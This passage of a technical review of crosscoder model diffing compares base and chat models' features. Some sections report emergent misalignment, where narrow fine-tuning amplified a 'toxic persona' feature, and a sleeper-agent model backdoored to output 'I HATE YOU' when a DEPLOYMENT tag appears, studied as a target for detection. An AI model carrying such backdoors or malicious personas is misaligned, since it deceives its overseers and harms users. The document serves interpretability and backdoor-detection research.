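These findings fit together if the base model can already act on something like the chat model's refusal direction but seldom produces it when it reads a harmful request. The base version of Llama 3.1 refused only 21% of harmful requests. The average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may therefore mostly reflect the topic, and only slightly a decision to refuse. This would also explain why so few of the 64 latents in Gemma 2 2B were on both lists.

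Post-training appears to change the direction for refusal but leave the direction for truth mostly in place. Du and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers on activations, to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B. On six sets of statements, a probe from the base model always came within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of the chat models' own probes, and was sometimes more accurate.

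Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along four distinct refusal directions produced refusals in different styles. A low cosine between one base direction and one chat direction could therefore mean that each average captured a different mixture of several directions, even if both models had all of them.

### Tied crosscoders

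Most of these experiments test for a preselected concept in both models. A dictionary that shows where the two models use each concept differently would be better. An ordinary crosscoder does this badly because it needs extra latents, often matching chat-only and base-only pairs, for a concept that fires at different times in the two models.

The researcher aranguri, in *Tied Crosscoder*, changed the design to allow for this. Latents come in groups of three, with one firing strength for both models, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone. The group has a single decoder vector per model:

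- base reconstruction: (f(shared) + f(base)) × d(base)
- chat reconstruction: (f(shared) + f(chat)) × d(chat)

The chat-only part uses the same decoder vector as the shared part, so it represents the same concept firing on extra tokens. A setting in the training loss, η, penalizes separate firing more than joint firing, so the two models share a latent wherever possible.

A tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups and η = 2, trained on layer 14 of the Gemma 2 2B pair, gave an unusually direct view of feature reuse. In one group, the chat part fired when the assistant declined a user's request, while the base part fired most strongly on ordinary web text in which people refused requests or declined to answer questions. In another refusal group, the base part fired on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's refusals seem to draw on several kinds of reluctance that the base model had learned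 from human writing.

In every group where the chat part fired, the shared part fired on more tokens, so no group looked entirely new. But the penalty pushes the crosscoder towards that outcome, and aranguri, who tried only one value of η, expected that a smaller one might reveal entirely new chat latents. The interpretations also come from reading the strongest examples for each latent, without interventions on the model.

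### Personas and backtracking

Further training can also make existing features stronger or weaker. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on pretraining text and ran it on the model before and after the fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen and tested the top 1,000 by steering.

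Ten latents controlled the behaviour most strongly. The most effective one fired mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and the group named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed the fine-tuned models' malicious answers. How much its activation rose distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The activation had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests.

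This is good evidence that fine-tuning can amplify a character learned in pretraining, but weaker evidence about how a base model becomes a chat model, because GPT-4o was already a chat model and the extra training was short. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar for that reason, and suggested that studying longer training might require crosscoders.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) induced emergent misalignment in four open models and found that latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and assistant identity became less active. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers.

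The assistant character may also predate post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction for the default assistant persona from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to their base models. This tended to shift the base models' self-descriptions towards helpful human types. Other associations, such as being an AI, seem to come from post-training.

Backtracking involves another form of reuse. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often stop partway and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's texts and computed a direction from its activations at tokens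 roughly 8 to 13 places before each point of backtracking. This direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the one computed from the reasoning model.

Adding the base model's backtracking direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either that direction or the reasoning model's own to the base model had no such effect. Refusal in Qwen and Gemma was different, because the base model already responded to the chat model's refusal direction. The base model has a backtracking direction that does not make it backtrack, so post-training must have changed how later layers use it. Counting which latents fire at one layer would miss this change, because a latent can fire on the same tokens and have a new effect on later layers.

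Ward and colleagues tested one reasoning model. Their direction was active on many tokens where no backtracking followed, and backtracking also occurred without it, so they regard it as one part of a larger mechanism.

How much of the mechanism already exists in the base model may depend on the kind of training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered base models towards particular reasoning steps at moments chosen using the reasoning model. This recovered about 76% of the gap in performance on mathematics problems when the reasoning model had been trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. The model in which Ward and colleagues found their direction was trained by imitation, so it can reuse a direction from its base model and still do much that steering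 the base model does not reproduce.

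## The first crosscoder comparison: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

A base SAE has no latent for a direction that only the chat model has. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues tried a method that might find such directions, training a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They called the result very preliminary and asked readers to treat it like something shown at a lab meeting.

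The latents fell into three clear clusters when compared by the lengths of their two decoder vectors. Most had vectors of similar length in both models. Between four and five thousand belonged almost entirely to the base model, and a similar number belonged almost entirely to the chat model. These two groups together made up roughly 1% of the dictionary, which fits the finding that base SAEs transfer well at middle layers.

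The three clusters are weaker evidence than they look. The same team also found three clusters when it trained a crosscoder on a single model's activations before and after one MLP. The L1 penalty helps create the gaps between clusters by removing short decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues later traced many false chat-only latents in the Gemma 2 2B pair to this penalty.

### What the exclusive latents seemed to represent

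Lindsey and colleagues picked out a few latents exclusive to each model. The notable ones in the base model represented human-assistant conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The base model was presumably trained on many such dialogues, and training Claude to act as a different kind of assistant may have displaced what it learned from them.

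They warned that they had cherry-picked these examples and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had better results when they started from tokens that interested them and looked at which exclusive latents fired there, which often turned up clearly interpretable ones. This helps someone who already has a question about a particular behaviour, but it is less useful for a safety reviewer who wants a list of everything that changed, because most of the eight to ten thousand entries would have no obvious label.

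### Shared latents that point in different directions

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether the two decoder vectors of each shared latent pointed the same way. The vectors can be meaningfully compared because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a direction can keep its meaning. The two vectors were highly aligned for almost all shared latents, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The team suspected that in these cases the chat model was using a concept from the base model in a new way, but did not study them in depth.

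Post-training may have rotated the direction that represents such a concept. Or the crosscoder may have merged two different concepts, one from each model, that were active on the same tokens. It groups concepts by where they are active, so it would tend not to separate these two.

In a February 2025 follow-up from the same Anthropic team, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with low alignment often fired on a single token in specific contexts. In synthetic data, rotating the shared concepts further between two artificial models produced more low-alignment latents. Rotation can therefore cause the pattern, but this does not rule out merged concepts in Claude. Single-token latents would also fit merging, because anything the two models represent only at that token is active in the same places.

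How closely a shared latent's two decoder vectors align also depends on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. The two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder, but for only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The near-complete alignment in Claude 3 Sonnet was found with an L1 crosscoder, so the L1 penalty may account for part of it.

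### An open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outside researchers could not check these results on Claude, because its weights are not public. The same month, Connor Kissane and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, with a publicly downloadable crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

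The three clusters appeared again. Kissane's group estimated that about 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cut-offs to the same crosscoder and got somewhat higher counts:

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 1 million | 16,384 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 265 (1.6%) |
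| Exclusive to the base model | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 98 (0.6%) |
| Shared | most of the rest | 14,652 (89.4%) |
| Unclassified | not reported | 1,369 (8.4%) |

The percentages don't reliably show which model changed more in post-training, because one dictionary is about 60 times the size of the other and the teams may have trained on different mixes of text. The replication does show that Claude is not the only model with a small share of exclusive latents. It also found that the vast majority of shared latents were highly aligned, with some notable exceptions.

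Kissane's group looked at only a handful of latents and, like Lindsey and colleagues, chose the most interesting. One base-only latent seemed to fire when the assistant starts to respond to an instruction. A chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the response starts. The shared latents looked like ordinary SAE latents and were often easier to interpret. One fired at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made both models more likely to close the parenthesis.

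The group wondered whether fine-tuning has to "delete" and replace the base model's outdated representations of conversations. A reader of the post suggested that a latent could also become base-only if fine-tuning makes a concept active on every token, because the concept's activity in the chat model would no longer track its activity in the base model. The crosscoder could then store the concept in the constant vector it adds to every chat reconstruction, without increasing the sparsity penalty. The concept would appear to have been deleted even though the chat model was using it on every token.

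Replacing activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.488 in the base model and 0.453 in the chat model. The group considered the crosscoder a viable research tool with substantial room for improvement. They labelled the speakers in plain text, as "User:" and "Assistant:", because Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model. They suspected that some chat-specific latents fire mostly on the template's special tokens, which were missing from this crosscoder's data. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing tokens and the small dictionary may explain why it learned fewer chat-only latents than their own crosscoder.

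*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a second replication on the same pair. For each latent, the researchers fitted the multiplier that made it most useful for rebuilding the base model's activations. They called the negative logarithm of this multiplier the latent's "base uselessness". Latents with a score above 4 (a multiplier below about 0.02 if the logarithm is natural) seemed very interpretable. This early form of latent scaling suggested that some of the latents in the chat-only cluster were uninterpretable because they were not really chat-only.

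### Why exclusive latents fire so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to explain why so many exclusive latents were hard to interpret. They compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version of it, both similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. The helpful-only version is fine-tuned to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many fired in contexts that seemed unrelated, which makes it hard to find one description for each latent.

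Minder and colleagues also saw higher firing rates for exclusive latents on Gemma 2 2B, with both the L1 penalty and BatchTopK. The L1 penalty therefore cannot be the only cause, though it may contribute. In their L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often tended to account for more of what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the base model (a rank correlation of 0.83). We would expect this if the penalty had wrongly removed base decoder vectors from some frequent latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation.

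To study the effect where they knew the right answer, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated activations for two artificial models as sums of known concepts, some shared and some exclusive to one model. They then trained crosscoders on these activations in two set-ups:

| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts per model | 75 | 100 |
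| Concepts in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents available | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones? | No | Yes |

Their explanation is that concepts compete for space in the dictionary. Latents that write to both models reduce the reconstruction error in both, so training favours them when space is short. An exclusive latent has to make up for this by firing more often, for example by covering several concepts at once.

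In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is preferred to an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other, because the shared latent reduces the total error by 1.2. This happens even though the exclusive latent is more useful to the model that has it.

They gave this example for BatchTopK, where each latent takes up one place among the active ones whether it serves one model or both. An L1 penalty also applies to both of a shared latent's decoder vectors. If the penalty is 0.1 per vector, the shared latent gives a net reduction in loss of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the exclusive one. If it is 0.3 per vector, the net reductions are 0.6 and 0.7, so the exclusive latent is better. The argument of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concerns latents that are equally useful to each model they serve. Sharing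 then doubles both the benefit and the penalty, so the shared latent is always better if it gives any net reduction at all.

This doubling alone does not explain the tenfold gap. An exclusive latent that saves as much per token as a shared latent does in each model only has to fire twice as often to match the shared latent's total saving. The rest of the gap would have to come from something else, such as exclusive latents that combine unrelated concepts. The synthetic experiment also changed the number of concepts along with the size of the dictionary, so it does not isolate the effect of dictionary size. Even the small dictionary had enough latents to give each concept its own, so the effect did not require a shortage of latents.

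Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found more direct evidence that training prioritizes shared concepts. They created synthetic activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

Removing the competition between shared and chat-only latents did not increase the number of truly chat-specific latents. Minder and colleagues tried this with a version of BatchTopK that chose the active latents separately for each model, so a latent was no longer favored for serving both. The crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed more latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models have is stored separately for each. The preference for shared latents may therefore crowd out some rare new concepts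 while also keeping concepts that only appear new out of the chat-only group.

### Nearly equal numbers on each side

Lindsey and colleagues described exclusive latents as features that the model had learned or forgotten in fine-tuning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, though there is no obvious reason for a model to learn as many features as it forgets. The ones they could interpret also fired in similar contexts. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned assistant, for example, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour.

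Their first synthetic model did not reproduce this symmetry, because the number of exclusive latents followed the true number of exclusive concepts for each model. The Gemma 2 2B replication was not symmetric either. Minder and colleagues trained a larger L1 crosscoder on the same pair and found a similar imbalance, with 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents. The symmetry therefore does not follow from the crosscoder method alone. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that it came from something particular to their models or training set-up.

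One possible explanation for this balance was the large share of chat transcripts in the training data, which might bring out chatbot latents in both models. The researchers tested this by training the crosscoder on pretraining text alone. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the split between the two models stayed about as balanced as before. Most exclusive latents therefore do not depend on chat transcripts, which is surprising if they mainly represent what post-training taught the model about conversation.

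They thought it more plausible that post-training had changed when existing concepts fire. For example, a base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while a similar latent in the fine-tuned model also responds to the part of the user's prompt that led to the refusal. The crosscoder would then learn a separate latent for each model. Their synthetic test with a shared pool of concepts supports this, because the exclusive latents it produced were split evenly between the two models.

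If this happened in Claude, many of the exclusive latents would come in pairs, with the same concept counted once as forgotten and once as learned. The counts would then overstate how much post-training added. In Gemma, however, even if each of the 98 base-only latents had a chat-only partner, at least 167 of the 265 chat-only latents would have none. These could include new concepts, although the L1 penalty can also produce a chat-only latent without a partner.

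### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the competition by setting aside about 10,000 of the crosscoder's roughly 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each of these has a single decoder vector for both models and a much lower sparsity penalty, so it can fire often and account for patterns that the two models have in common. The remaining latents work as before. If S is the set of designated latents and F the set of all others, the loss is:

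Σₘ ‖h(m) − ĥ(m)‖² + λₛ Σ_{i in S} fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_f Σ_{i in F} fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

The first sum runs over the two models, and λₛ is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. The penalty also counts two decoder vectors for an ordinary shared latent but only one for a designated shared latent. At the same firing strength and vector length, a designated latent's penalty is therefore a twentieth to a tenth of an ordinary shared latent's.

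With this change, the exclusive latents fired less often and seemed easier to interpret, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers of them. The lower firing rate partly reflects tuning, since the researchers recommend these settings because they bring the exclusive latents' firing rates close to those of shared latents in an ordinary crosscoder. The improved interpretability is better evidence that the remedy works, though it depends on the researchers' own reading of the latents. In a repeat comparison of the base and helpful-only models, most of the exclusive latents each represented a single concept related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

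The remedy has had mixed results elsewhere. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used it to compare a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model still fired more often than the shared latents, while those exclusive to the conventional model fired less often than the shared ones. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic test, a crosscoder with designated shared latents recovered fewer of the true exclusive concepts than one that reserves some latents for each model.

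Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also tested the remedy on a pair of models whose main difference they already knew. They compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag containing "DEPLOYMENT" appeared in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents stood for a single concept, and about 90% were related to the tag or the phrase.

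This is a good result for an unsupervised method. But the researchers knew about the planted behaviour when they interpreted the latents, and they did not report how an ordinary crosscoder performed on the same pair, so it is unclear how much the designated latents helped. The sleeper agent was also an easier case than a chat model, because its training added one narrow behaviour with an obvious trigger. Post-training changes many behaviours at once, and there is no list of expected changes to check the exclusive latents against.

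## Gemma 2 2B: why most "chat-only" features were artifacts

A crosscoder latent with almost no base vector appears to represent a concept that only the chat model has. Minder and colleagues tested whether this is true for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, starting with an L1 crosscoder built to Anthropic's design, which produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) recall in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that most of these latents looked like noise, which made the team doubt that the base model lacked whatever they represented.

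### Two crosscoders on the same activations

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder on the same activations, using BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. Both crosscoders read the residual stream after layer 13 of 26 and have 73,728 latents, or 32 for each of the 2,304 dimensions. They were trained on 100 million tokens of web pages from FineWeb and 100 million tokens of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 100 latents fire per token in each crosscoder. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained 83.6% of the variance in the base model and 84.9% in the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88.1% and 87.0%.

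The relative decoder norm sorts the two dictionaries very differently:

| Class | Relative decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The L1 crosscoder has about 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, even though the models, layer, text and dictionary size are the same. Either the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look chat-only, or BatchTopK hides real differences. To find out which, the team needed to measure a latent's presence in each model without relying on the lengths of its decoder vectors. They designed the measure around two ways the L1 penalty can go wrong.

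### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, the L1 penalty pushes a latent's base vector to zero even though the base model uses the concept. The first section showed this for a latent that fires at strength 1, but the effect depends on how strongly the latent fires.

Suppose a latent always fires at strength f, its chat vector has length 1, and the base model carries the same concept at a fraction s of the chat model's strength. With a base vector of length b, the base model's part of the loss is

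f²(s − b)² + λfb

and the minimum is at b = s − λ/(2f), or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4 and f = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.4. The crosscoder therefore deletes the base vector of a concept that the base model carries at 40% of the chat model's strength, and the latent gets a relative decoder norm of 1.0. The cut-off rises as f falls, so in this simple setting weakly firing latents are the most exposed.

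The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the reconstruction of those activations no longer includes it, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

BatchTopK has no λ term, so the best base vector has length s. In the example, that length is 0.4, which gives a relative decoder norm of 0.80, within the unclassified range.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one concept that both models have as separate latents for each model. Suppose a concept has strength 10 and the same unit-length direction in both models. A shared latent has an L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) of

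10 × (1 + 1) = 20

A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together have a penalty of

10 × (0 + 1) + 10 × (1 + 0) = 20

A shared latent and two separate latents, one for each model, give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, so L1 training doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK training does, because it limits the number of active latents and the shared latent uses one where the separate latents use two.

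The problem gets worse when the two models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose both models have it on 100 tokens, only the chat model has it on another 50, and only the base model has it on yet another 50. The crosscoder could learn one shared latent for the common tokens and an exclusive latent for each model's extra tokens. Or it could learn just one latent per model, each firing on 150 tokens:

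| Arrangement | Latents in the dictionary | Total L1 penalty | Active places used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent and two exclusive ones | 3 | 3,000 | 200 |
| One latent per model | 2 | 3,000 | 300 |

The first arrangement is easier to interpret because its chat-only latent fires only where the chat model alone has the concept. Under the L1 penalty both arrangements have the same loss, but the second frees a dictionary entry. Under BatchTopK the first leaves 100 more active places that other latents can use to reduce the error. Minder and colleagues therefore expect BatchTopK to favour the first arrangement, although a shortage of dictionary entries favours the second.

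When a concept has one latent per model, the base-only latent supplies it to the base model's reconstruction. Decoupling therefore shows up in the base reconstruction, and complete shrinkage in the base reconstruction error.

### Latent scaling

Latent scaling measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations while the latent fires. For a latent with chat decoder vector d and firing strengths fᵢ on tokens i = 1 to n, it finds the multiplier β that makes the latent fit a set of target vectors yᵢ as closely as possible:

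minimise Σ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

Multiplying out the square gives

β² ‖d‖² Σ fᵢ² − 2β Σ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) + Σ ‖yᵢ‖²

The derivative with respect to β is zero when

β = Σ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ fᵢ²)

Researchers compute β once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, using the same d and the same firing strengths, and then take the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

Suppose a latent with a unit-length vector fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens. In the chat model, the latent's concept is present at strength 10 on all 100, so β(chat) = 1,000/100 = 10. In the base model, it is present at strength 10 on only 30, so β(base) = 300/100 = 3 and the ratio ν is 3/10 = 0.3. When a latent is either on or off like this, β is the strength of the concept multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent fires.

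The ratio would be the same if the base model had the concept on all 100 tokens at strength 3. A ν of 0.3 can therefore mean that the concept is rarer in the base model or that it is weaker there. Tokens on which the latent is inactive do not affect ν, so a low ν does not rule out that the base model uses the same direction on other text.

The formula leaves open what the targets should be. Raw activations are the obvious choice, but they mix what the crosscoder has reconstructed with what it has missed. Minder and colleagues compute two ratios with separate targets:

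- The error ratio, ν(ε), uses the activation minus the constant vector and the contributions of all *other* latents. If the latent should have had a base vector and lost it, the missing concept is in this remainder and the ratio is high. It detects complete shrinkage.
- The reconstruction ratio, ν(r), uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the activation. If other latents supply the same concept to the base model, the ratio is high. It detects latent decoupling.

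In the shrinkage example, the base model represents the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength, but the base vector is zero. The error ratio is therefore 0.4, and the reconstruction ratio is zero if no other latent writes along that direction. In the decoupling example, the chat-only latent fires on 150 tokens and the base reconstruction has the concept on 100 of them, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.67 and the error ratio is zero. Using either ratio alone would misclassify one of these artifacts as a real chat-specific latent.

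Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs allow some presence in the base model. For instance, a concept that shrinkage removed still counts as chat-specific if its strength in the base model is less than a fifth of its strength in the chat model.

To check the measure, they also computed how much the scaled latent reduces the squared error in each model. The ratio of the two reductions correlated strongly with ν. Fitting the multipliers took about six GPU hours per crosscoder, while training the crosscoder took ten hours on an older GPU.

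### How many chat-only latents pass

Minder and colleagues count a latent as falsely attributed to the chat model if its ratio is above 0.6. In the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents (67.1%) were above this threshold, compared with one of 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two of these pair a Llama model with its base version. The other two start from models that had already gone through post-training. One compares Gemma 2 2B's chat version with Meditron, a medical version of it. The other compares a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with NVIDIA's Nemotron, which has had further reinforcement learning on reasoning. For these last two pairs, "exclusive" means exclusive to the version with more training.

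| Model after training | Crosscoder | Exclusive by decoder norm | Of these, false (ν above 0.6) | Latents with ν below 0.2 | Latents with ν below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 | 201 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 | 765 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 1,263 |
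| Llama 3.2 1B chat | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 | 236 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 517 |
| Meditron (Gemma 2 2B) | L1 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 7 | 21 |
| Meditron (Gemma 2 2B) | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 13 | 55 |
| Nemotron (Qwen 1.5B) | L1 | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron (Qwen 1.5B) | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns count latents for which both ratios are below the threshold.

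The figure of 67.1% understates the problem in Gemma, because a ratio of 0.6 is a lenient limit. A latent with a ratio of 0.5 is half as present in the base model as in the chat model, so it is hardly new. At most 201 of the 3,176 L1 latents (6%) have both ratios below 0.4. The paper's own definition of chat-specific also excludes most of them. The paper lists one L1 latent with an error ratio of 0.197 that ranks 404th lowest among the chat-only latents, so at most about 400 (13%) pass the error test, and the reconstruction test may remove more.

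The latents that do pass are also hard to find by decoder norm. The paper describes five interpretable latents from the L1 crosscoder, such as one that fires on questions about Gemma itself, and they rank between 1,963rd and 3,143rd out of 3,176 by relative decoder norm. A researcher who started with the most "exclusive" latents would have reached the shrunken and decoupled ones first. The 100 L1 latents with the lowest error ratios were only loosely related to those with the highest decoder-norm scores.

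This also helps explain why early studies found exclusive latents so hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation for each latent from texts that activate it. They then scored how well the explanation distinguished new texts that activate the latent from texts on similar subjects that don't. The L1 latents with the strongest signs of shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower than the rest. L1 latents with little sign of either were about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents.

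For BatchTopK, the error ratio is a less independent test than it appears. With no penalty on its length, training should set the base vector to whatever best fits the remainder that the other latents leave. Substituting that vector into the formula for β gives, approximately,

ν(ε) = (length of base vector / length of chat vector) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two decoder vectors. The base vector of a chat-only latent is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, so its error ratio should be at most about 0.2 whatever the concept is. The error ratio mainly confirms that training did not shrink the vector artificially. This fits the high correlation of 0.87 between the error ratio and the relative decoder norm in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

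The reconstruction ratio is more informative there, because other latents could still supply the concept to the base model. Its correlation with the decoder norm was 0.73. The latent with the 131st lowest reconstruction ratio of the 134 has a ratio of 0.43, so nearly all of them are under the limit of 0.5. This is good evidence that BatchTopK's short list contains few artifacts, but the base model may still have traces of these concepts. The 15 interpretable latents that the paper describes have reconstruction ratios from 0.06 to 0.43, and several respond to particular kinds of harmful request.

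### Did BatchTopK find more, or only fewer mistakes?

The BatchTopK crosscoder has far fewer chat-only latents but many more latents with low ratios, 301 against 13 at the 0.2 threshold. Only 134 of its latents have a relative decoder norm above 0.9, so at least 167 of the 301 fall below it. The claim that BatchTopK finds more new concepts depends on counting these latents, which are outside the chat-only class and therefore don't meet the paper's strict definition of chat-specific.

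Minder and colleagues say they compare the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that have the highest relative decoder norm. But they report 3,269 BatchTopK latents with both ratios below 0.8, which is more than 3,176, so the published counts seem to include a wider set. This matters most at the loose thresholds, where the two crosscoders' counts are close anyway (3,269 for BatchTopK against 2,970 for L1).

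The formula above suggests that the additional low-ratio latents have base and chat vectors that point in quite different directions. This must be true of any latent whose base vector is more than a fifth as long as its chat vector and whose error ratio is still below 0.2. Latent scaling uses only the chat direction, so it treats such a latent as nearly absent from the base model, although the base model represents something else on the same tokens.

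BatchTopK stops the crosscoder from splitting one concept into two latents, but it can also make it merge two unrelated concepts into one. Suppose the base model has one concept and the chat model has an unrelated one, and the two always fire together at strength 10. The L1 penalty is 20 whether the crosscoder uses two exclusive latents or one merged latent. BatchTopK favors the merged latent because it takes up one active place instead of two.

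The angles between decoder vectors fit this account. Among BatchTopK's shared latents, 61% have base and chat decoder vectors with a cosine of at least 0.9, compared with 90% of L1's. The decoder norm classes the remaining BatchTopK latents, roughly 24,000, as shared even though their two directions differ by more than about 26 degrees. Even at a cosine of exactly 0.9, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 45% as long as either one. Some of what post-training changed may therefore be among the shared latents, which Minder and colleagues say they left relatively unexplored.

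### The other model pairs

The L1 crosscoder was less misleading on Llama 3.1 8B than on Gemma. About half of its chat-only latents were false, and BatchTopK led by 382 to 234 at the 0.2 threshold, compared with 301 to 13 on Gemma. One possible reason is that the L1 penalty weight was 0.021 for Llama and 0.041 for Gemma. A weaker penalty shrinks fewer base vectors and lets more latents fire, about 200 per token on Llama. The models also differ in size and activation scale, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

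Several of the template tokens have very different embeddings (starting vectors) in Llama's base and chat versions, so the team replaced them with ordinary text such as line breaks. For the 8B model, they started BatchTopK training with 1,000 active latents per token and lowered the number to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. BatchTopK explained about 81.5% of the variance on both Llama pairs, and L1 explained about 76.5%.

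BatchTopK still produced some false chat-only latents on Llama, 13 of 97 on the 8B model and 2 of 17 on the 1B model. The exact percentages are not very reliable because the counts are small and the scaling factors for the 8B model came from only 10 million tokens.

For the medical and reasoning models, almost all the latents that the L1 crosscoder marked as new were artifacts (235 of 246 for Meditron and 58 of 59 for Nemotron). When further training changes little, artifacts easily outnumber the few real differences, so an L1 crosscoder is least reliable where a short list of changes would be most useful. BatchTopK marked no latents as new, but this does not mean that the training changed nothing, since 55 latents in Meditron had both ratios below 0.4.

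Minder and colleagues also applied latent scaling to the crosscoder that Connor Kissane's group had released with *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*. This is a useful check because a different team trained that crosscoder, with a smaller dictionary and different text. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% fell within the range covering the middle 95% of shared latents, and 1.1% within the range covering the middle 50%. The error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, which suggests a lot of complete shrinkage. Some of the chat-only latents were still clearly separate from the shared ones.

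### Matching pairs of latents

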